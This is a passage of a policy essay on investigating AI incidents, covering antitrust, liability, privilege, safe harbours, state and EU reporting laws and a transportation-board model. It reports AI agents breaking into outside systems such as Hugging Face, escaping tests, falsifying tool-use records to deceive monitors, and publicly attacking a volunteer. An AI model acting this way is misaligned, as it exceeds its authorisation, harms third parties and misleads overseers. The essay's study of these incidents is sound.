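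But uncertainty can deter a cautious company from doing something legal. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. This year the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, urged them to address AI safety specifically. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

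The companies' public exchange has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's call for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk. The suit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of incident evidence, but it shows that consumers can sue even when officials are unconcerned.

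The obvious next step is for the developers to request a *business review letter*. They would send the Justice Department their draft procedure, and the department would say whether it intends to challenge it. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance of this kind. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the European Commission, though a US court may find it persuasive. The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December is no substitute, because *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as covering how prosecutors will judge a company's controls and creating no new obligations.

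### A club of large firms

The opposite worry is that the largest developers will cooperate too closely. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

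Companies can use safety standards to block a competitor's product. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes, who said that plastic pipes were a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued one of them, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel company from antitrust liability.

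Rules for investigations could shut out competitors less visibly. Large developers could require a secure reading room, a permanent team of outside evaluators or thousands of replays after every incident, all of which they can afford and a start-up can't. They could also require every developer to keep transcripts of its agents' runs. A developer of open models can't do this, or recall a model after an incident, because other people download its models and run them on their own machines. Even a voluntary procedure would keep start-ups and developers of open models out of the market if customers or insurers insisted on it.

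The risk is real, but it depends much more on what the rules require than on whether there are rules. Keeping evidence is cheap. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of ten million tokens each take up 52 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Analyzing the evidence is the expensive part, and a common fund could pay for that.

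The problem for open models mostly disappears if whoever runs the agent has to keep the transcripts. The models' developers could instead publish hashes of each version and keep their training records. Open models also make one part of an investigation easier, since anyone can rerun the exact model without asking permission.

The group's decision rule also matters. The steel makers succeeded because a majority vote favors whoever brings the most people. Under rough consensus, they would have had to answer the plastic makers' technical arguments. Small and open-model developers should have seats from the start, with their travel paid, and the group should explain why a cheaper alternative to each requirement wouldn't do. The group should also stay separate from any body that decides which models are safe to release, such as the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A company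 that fails to keep its logs deserves criticism, but its largest competitors shouldn't be able to use that failure to block its products from the market.

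## Candour, liability and protection for those who report

People other than competitors could also use an incident report against the developer that wrote it. To be useful, the report has to cover what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when.

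On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, the same number the outside investigators had published a month earlier. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

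LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). What the company's staff did and knew therefore matters more. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI's own technical report could help prove this, because it describes the alert of 27 June and the advice that there was no need to stop the run. Courts usually exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but make an exception for a party's own statements.

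Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safety measures. His motion cites the Hugging Face break-in, two other intrusions and several dozen further cases that were public by 25 September, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

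### Privilege and the Capital One report

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that written records of harm are risky to keep because each side in a US lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, a process called *discovery*. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and has waited eight years for companies to contribute in the way he hoped. He suggests that in-house lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might improve one company's products, but other developers would learn little from a requirement that doesn't describe the incident behind it.

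Companies can withhold some documents. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a company normally loses it by showing the communication to outsiders. *Work-product protection* covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Capital One, an American bank, tried to use the second of these after a hacker stole data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already paid Mandiant, a security company, to be on call for incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to them. Mandiant's report went to the lawyers first, and then to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants.

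In May 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had threatened to sue. The report's wide circulation was evidence that the bank had wanted it for ordinary business reasons, though circulation alone didn't remove the protection.

This would make reports written under a common procedure for AI incidents hard to protect from disclosure. If developers agree in advance to write a technical report after every serious incident, they will write each one whether or not they expect a lawsuit. Sharing the reports with rivals would make their business purpose more obvious. Most federal appeals courts also reject the argument that a company can show the government a privileged document and still withhold it from plaintiffs.

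A company can run two investigations, one for its engineers and one for its lawyers. Target, an American retailer, did this after a data breach in 2013, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' version. But this arrangement gives lawyers a reason to keep detail out of the engineers' version. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with people in the field. It found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report.

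### Telling investors

A company that sells shares to the public has a further reason to be careful. Under US law, buyers can sue it over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration document without having to prove that it meant to deceive them.

Anthropic filed its IPO document in October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says the risks include models gaining access to third parties' systems and lawsuits over harm that models cause. The company also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An earlier, confidential version already warned that models may be aware of being evaluated, which significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety, as quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks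 to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

General warnings like these don't protect a company that leaves out something specific. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. The parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. After the press reported the memo, shareholders sued, and in 2021 an appeals court let much of the case proceed, partly because Alphabet had described a problem that had already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

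A candid incident report could play the same role as that memo. METR's eight-week review of Anthropic's break-ins was still under way when Anthropic filed. If the reviewers found something investors would care about, the company would have to tell investors too or risk a lawsuit. This could encourage disclosure, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to argue over every sentence in a draft.

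Some of Anthropic's rivals, including Google and Amazon, own part of it. Once Anthropic is listed, telling a shareholder privately about a serious incident could oblige the company to tell the public too, unless the shareholder has agreed to keep the information confidential. A shared procedure should therefore include a confidentiality agreement from the start.

### How aviation protects a pilot's report

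A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that limits how information reported in good faith can be used against the reporter. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system, but it also licenses and punishes pilots, who were reluctant to confess to it. NASA has therefore received the reports since 1976.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes reporting his own mistake to NASA. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay out of controlled airspace, and he thought he had permission to enter. He flew through a corner of it, and nothing happened. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. They send the part with the pilot's name back to the pilot, stamped with the date, and keep no copy.

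The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
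- The pilot sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when he or she should have known about it.

The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached. The waiver also does not stop an injured person from suing.

SAFE, the proposed reporting exchange, copies the aviation system's confidential reporting but, as TinyFish notes, includes no formal safe harbour. The aviation rules would not have protected most of SAFE's reports anyway, because they exclude accidents and crimes. An agent breaking into a stranger's database is more like an accident than a minor airspace violation, and it may involve a crime.

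The aviation model suits near-misses much better, such as when an agent keeps trying a connection its sandbox blocks. Even then, anonymity would be as hard to maintain as in a joint exercise. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate their reports as well as anonymise them. Aggregation would work for a count of blocked escapes, but an investigator needs the details. Removing names would protect individual engineers better than companies, since each of the largest developers employs thousands of people.

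### Keeping the official report out of court

US law treats aviation accidents differently. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings under its own name, but 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) bars anyone from using any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages arising from it.

The Board interprets "report" narrowly, to mean the document in which it states its conclusions, including the probable cause. The investigators' separate factual reports are admissible, and investigators can testify about what they saw but not about their opinions. If a plane crashes after a bolt cracks, for example, the victims' families can use the investigators' measurements of the crack, but they need their own expert to persuade the jury that the crack caused the crash.

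The bar applies only to damages suits, so it doesn't prevent the FAA or a prosecutor from acting. The conclusions are public, so a plaintiff's lawyer can still use them to work out where to look for evidence.

The statute protects one public agency's reports, so it would not cover the inquiry by METR and Redwood at OpenAI. A similar law for AI would have to name the investigators whose conclusions it protects. It should not protect OpenAI's own technical report, because a developer could then keep its worst admissions out of court by putting them in its own report.

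### Pooling medical errors

Health care is a closer parallel to rival developers, because competing hospitals compare their own failures. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send reports and analyses to a *patient safety organisation*, which the US health department lists as qualified. Plaintiffs normally can't obtain this material or use it in court. It stays confidential after the hospital has shared it, which ordinary privilege doesn't guarantee.

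Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of morphine. The patient's lawyer can get the chart, which records the drug, the dose and the time. The hospital also concludes, in an analysis prepared for the safety organisation, that two vials looked too similar, but the lawyer can't get that analysis. If five other hospitals report the same confusion, the organisation can warn all its members about the vials.

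The Act doesn't protect medical records, bills or other original documents, even if a hospital sends in copies. It also doesn't protect information that the hospital collects separately for another purpose. Protected material can be disclosed in a criminal case if a judge first examines it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime that the prosecutor can't reasonably get elsewhere.

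The boundary has led to disputes where another law requires a report. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals couldn't use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law obliged them to make or keep. AI developers would face the same dispute, since California and the EU already require reports on some incidents. A protected analysis would have to be a separate document from the legally required report.

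### Does protection increase reporting?

Denmark provides the clearest before-and-after figures. In 2001 it passed a law that kept aviation reports confidential and protected people who reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or drug and alcohol abuse. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. However, the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone.

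The American aviation system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 8,000 a month before the pandemic. This growth is weaker evidence, because air traffic increased and filing a report became much easier. The bar on the Board's conclusions can't be tested this way, because airlines have to report accidents with or without the bar.

The evidence from health care is mixed. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those said the feedback had helped them prevent harm. But these hospitals were judging a programme they had chosen to join. Uncertainty about the legal protection still discouraged some hospitals from taking part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in 2024 that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced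 data that researchers couldn't compare.

Fear of punishment is only one reason incidents go unreported. An earlier study by the inspector general, using cases from 2008, found that hospitals' internal systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients, largely because staff didn't think the others were reportable. A safe harbour can't fix that, and it can't help an AI developer report a break-in that it hasn't noticed.

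### The proposals for AI

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A developer would still be liable for the incident, but reporting it would not make its legal position worse. Only developers that contributed information would receive any from the others.

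In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended piloting safe harbours to encourage candid and early reports. The pilots would be part of a wider scheme that also covered near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The most serious cases would be investigated independently, whether or not the developer wanted it. Combining these measures is sensible because a protected report is much more credible if somebody can check it.

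LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two ways Europe could protect companies that report incidents. The stronger option, modelled on aviation, would protect them from sanctions. Under the softer option, the European AI Office would announce that it treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and will focus on monitoring them instead of punishing them. Europe's voluntary code already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protection is modest because a court could still draw its own conclusions from the report.

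LawAI also mentions that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with packages. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report. If so, clearer definitions would help more than a safe harbour.

These proposals differ in who could put them into effect. An agency can often adopt a policy of not seeking penalties, as the FAA does. But neither an agency's promise nor a contract between developers can bind a plaintiff in a California court. Protecting analysis from discovery there would require legislation, ideally a federal law that applies in state courts, as the medical one does. Without such a law, developers can promise not to use one another's reports in lawsuits or advertising, but they would still have to comply with a subpoena.

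Other bills and schemes use similar words for different protections. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April would limit when people can sue developers over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) says developers would qualify if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. That would excuse the harm itself, not just protect the report, so a victim could lose even after fully proving negligence. The safe harbour described in SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) is useful for outside researchers who test AI systems, but it wouldn't protect a developer that reports its own failure.

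### Would it shield negligence?

Critics worry that a careless developer could escape liability by reporting everything, leaving its victims without proof. Liability is also one of the few reasons for a company to take voluntary rules seriously. In its assessment of a proposed American framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other obligations.

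The usual reply is to protect the analysis and leave the facts available, as aviation and medical laws do. Victims then have everything they would have had if nobody had written the analysis. They may be better off, because the developer has a reason to preserve its records and investigate properly.

This reply is weaker for AI than for medicine. A lawyer can read a patient's chart in an afternoon. At OpenAI, the facts filled more than a thousand transcripts, and the investigators needed a lot of computing to analyse them. A small company that received the transcripts without the analysis would have the facts but couldn't do much with them.

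The law should protect a developer only if it gives a plain factual account that anyone can use in court. The account would set out what the agent did and when, what the staff saw and what they did about it, with references to the logs. The developer should lose the protection if it destroys evidence, deliberately leaves out something important or reports late without a good reason. The common fund for assisting victims could pay an expert to check the account against the transcripts.

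### Sorting one report

Suppose an agent under test breaks into a parcel company's database and copies 2,000 customers' addresses. A monitor raises an alert on Monday, an engineer writes in a chat that it is probably a false alarm, and the run continues until Thursday. The developer tells the parcel company on Friday. Investigators later rerun the agent 400 times from a point shortly before the break-in, and it breaks in during 12 of those runs. The table shows how a law that combined the medical rule with these conditions would treat the developer's report.

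| Part of the report | Protected from use in a damages suit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, raw chain of thought and network logs | No | They existed before anyone investigated |
| Timeline of the break-in and list of copied files | No | This is the factual account that the law requires |
| Monday's alert and the engineer's chat message | No | They show what the company knew at the time |
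| The engineer's later interview with investigators | Yes | People speak more freely, and the plaintiff can still question the engineer under oath |
| The result of 12 break-ins in 400 reruns | Yes, if the developer keeps the model and settings | The plaintiff's expert can repeat the test |
| The conclusion that an impossible task made the break-in likelier | Yes | It is analysis written to prevent another incident |
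| Advice on which safeguards to add | Yes | Same reason |
| The repairs that the developer made | Partly | US courts already refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, but may admit it for other purposes |
| The message sent to the parcel company on Friday | No | The company needs it and already has it |

The parcel company would still have a good case. It could use the alert, the chat message and the three further days of testing, which are better evidence of negligence than the investigators' opinion about impossible tasks. Rival developers would receive the protected parts, including the 3% rate and the advice on safeguards, which they can use to prevent similar incidents.

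Some of the developer's secrets would reach the parcel company's lawyers through the transcripts. A judge can limit who reads such material, as courts routinely do in trade-secret cases. Regulators and prosecutors could also still use the unprotected facts against the developer. An agency might reduce the penalty because the developer reported promptly, but it should not be allowed to if the engineer had known on Monday that the break-in was real and let it continue.

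## National law and official investigators

A developer that never writes an incident report avoids most of these legal risks, so candid companies are worse off unless the law makes everyone report. Under national law, one government can order the companies in its jurisdiction to report an incident or open their records. Companies can't opt out as they could with a voluntary agreement, and other governments don't have to agree as they would with a treaty.

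OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state could bind all four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests. Its orders have much less force abroad. An investigator couldn't use them to get the records of a developer in Beijing or the logs of a victim in Australia.

### What developers must report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which can take four forms:

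- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that spend billions on training can easily afford that penalty.

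New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), they shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report *serious incidents*. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and developers that sign it can use it to show they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta refused.

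| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | One of the four forms above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | None required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None required |
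| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required, but the AI Office can demand information and test the model |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same | The developer supplies its own root-cause analysis |

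None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised. Data protection laws often require a warning when an intruder takes personal data, but most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

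### The Hugging Face case under these rules

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill in 2024, now says the narrower law was a mistake.

The fourth trigger comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their tool use, which was arguably an attempt to deceive whoever monitored them. But the clear cases were only small tests, and it would be hard to argue that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

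OpenAI tied its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, within New York's 72-hour deadline, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing. The public lacked an investigation that OpenAI didn't control, and neither state's law provides one.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the incident. No rule obliged the office to investigate, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, from the German site Hardwareluxx, the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more on security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission has not announced a breach or a penalty.

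The AI Office's powers over these developers only began on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore already has much of the power to compel cooperation that outside investigators at OpenAI lacked.

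It is uncertain whether the office can use that power here. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, agents could spend weeks probing OpenAI's internal package store, and the office would have no authority to act until they escaped.

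Lawyers also disagree about whether the break-in was a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report it, although similar incidents in future might not qualify. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

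Even if the EU wins these arguments, it will be checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the AI Act, which is a different question from why the agents attacked and what other developers should change. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely.

### Why the triggers miss incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to find out systematically how reporting rules fail. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention, including whether AI was a cause, whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, and how severe and reversible the harm was. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the result would change. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two an alert and three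 no international response.

The exercise exposed several weaknesses in SB 53 and the AI Act. Most of their reporting triggers require confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but can't see what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

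Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require a firm to count computer failures together if they have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would help with a fault like Irregular's, which affected four developers. But four break-ins that injured nobody would not meet a threshold based on injuries even if counted together, so the rule would only work alongside a trigger that doesn't depend on harm.

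Evidence for such patterns is scattered across developers, so no single company can tell that its incident is one of four unless the others share data. Gomez and colleagues think this sharing is possible with suitable anonymisation. They also describe a *detection asymmetry*, in which developers see nearly all the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. In one of the ten cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent's operator and model remain unidentified.

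The study explains how gaps arise better than it measures them. The researchers tested their own criteria on ten incidents they selected, and other assessors might classify some differently. The study covers the law as of April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, though that case fits the first weakness well.

Another gap is in who has to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a worm might run on strangers' machines, using models too small for SB 53 to cover, so no developer would have records to hand over.

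### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI made seven recommendations for state and EU rules in its September brief. For each one, the right-hand column adds a case from 2026 to which it would have applied.

| Recommendation | Case |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near-misses | OpenAI's agents set up a message board weeks before they attacked anyone outside |
| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | Nearly all the year's known cases |
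| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near-misses | OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face detected an intruder, but only OpenAI could identify it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some transcripts from the attack broke off early or had gaps |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI's own account could help those suing it |
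| Require repair plans, check them and spread the lessons | One faulty test affected four developers, who learned of it separately |

The fifth recommendation is the cheapest, and it should come first because even an investigator with full legal powers can't read a log that the developer has deleted.

California may adopt some of this. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, released in November, would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and have the state license auditors, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, which would reduce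 what a METR employee called the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The auditors would have to give regulators unredacted findings.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the proposals would also have the Office of Emergency Services investigate after each order to shut down a model. But an investigation should follow a serious incident whether or not it requires a shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had ended a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so the state would have had little reason to order one.

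The legislature would have to pass these recommendations. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A lawsuit can compel evidence too, but the documents go to the other side's lawyers, and a judge may keep the most useful ones confidential.

### The White House's reporting process

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that an agent has broken out. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

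The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

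By November the task force was offering incentives instead. It urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic account of a Bloomberg story. Michael was still working out reporting protocols with the companies. On 3 December the White House announced dates for auditors and internal controls, but its statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't mention the reporting process.

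Developers are therefore told to report immediately, but the task force has not specified what happens if they don't. As Hoefer explains, the voluntary guide from NIST, NSA and CISA defines control incidents and near-misses and creates channels for reporting them to the three agencies, but the task force is also concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A company that wants to comply still has to guess which of those count. A process run by a defence official may also stay secret, in which case competitors would learn nothing from it.

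### How the transportation board investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board shows how an official investigator can work. US law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the FAA. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same political party.

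The Board can enter an accident site, examine any related records and equipment, and issue subpoenas, which a court will enforce. It can't fine anyone or ground a plane. Under its rules, an investigation has no opposing parties and doesn't determine liability or blame. The Board decides on a *probable cause* and makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond to these within 90 days but can reject them.

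Companies help with the work through the *party system*. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. The investigation worked roughly like this:

1. The Board sent a team and named the parties. These are organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved and who can supply technical experts. They included Boeing, Alaska Airlines and Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the plane's body. The FAA takes part by right.
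2. Each party agreed in writing to follow the Board's directions and not to release information without permission. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.
3. Board staff led groups of party experts, who collected and checked the facts together.
4. The parties could then submit their own conclusions in writing, but only Board staff wrote the analysis.
5. The Board's members voted on the probable cause at a public meeting in June 2025.

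Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair damaged rivets nearby, and nobody had put the bolts back. Boeing and Spirit each had an interest in blaming the other. Both had experts in the inquiry, but neither controlled it.

The Board could also punish a party that broke the rules. When Boeing gave journalists unreleased details and its own view of the cause in June 2024, the Board cut off its access to investigative information. But the Board's powers didn't help where evidence was missing. Boeing had no record of who removed the panel, and the cockpit voice recorder had already overwritten the audio from the accident.

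### What the party system offers rivals

The table compares the Board's control over an investigation with the terms that METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI.

| Who controls | At OpenAI | At the transportation board |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI and the investigators agreed the questions; OpenAI set the dates | The Board |
| Data | OpenAI selected the transcripts | The Board, by subpoena if necessary |
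| Redaction | OpenAI | The Board, within laws that protect trade secrets |
| Payment | METR's donors, with computing credits from OpenAI | Congress; parties pay their own experts |
| Publication | METR and Redwood, after OpenAI's review | The Board |

An inquiry into Irregular's faulty test could have included Irregular and the four developers as parties. Irregular and Anthropic disagree about what the episode shows about the models. If a board had investigated, experts from both would have examined the same logs, and its staff would have drawn the conclusions.

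The parties would need to be kept more separate than in aviation, because Google's engineers shouldn't read Anthropic's raw chains of thought. Each developer could work with the board's staff on its own transcripts, and only the staff would compare them. A competitor can be a party only if it was involved in the incident, so Anthropic wouldn't have been one in the Hugging Face case and would have learned from the published report.

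Critics of the party system object that it lets companies help investigate accidents for which they may later be sued. RAND, a research institute, warned of this conflict of interest in a 2000 study that the Board had commissioned. Parties see the evidence months before victims' families, who can't join the inquiry. A manufacturer may also have information that investigators don't think to ask for. After a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, the investigation focused on vapour in a heated fuel tank. Boeing had studied overheating tanks on a military version in 1980, but the investigators didn't see that study until 1999.

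The usual defence is that the parties watch one another. That would work for Irregular's test but much less well at OpenAI, where only one company understood the model. RAND recommended bringing in independent experts from universities and government laboratories. An AI board should do this from the start, with people from METR or the UK's AI Security Institute in every group.

### Whether AI should have its own board

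In 2024, before the recent break-ins, CSET proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. In September 2026 a group of experts called for a new federal agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), which quotes the argument that "luck is no substitute for the law". The experts have a strong case. The inquiry at OpenAI produced valuable findings, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it, and Meta and Google have not announced anything similar.

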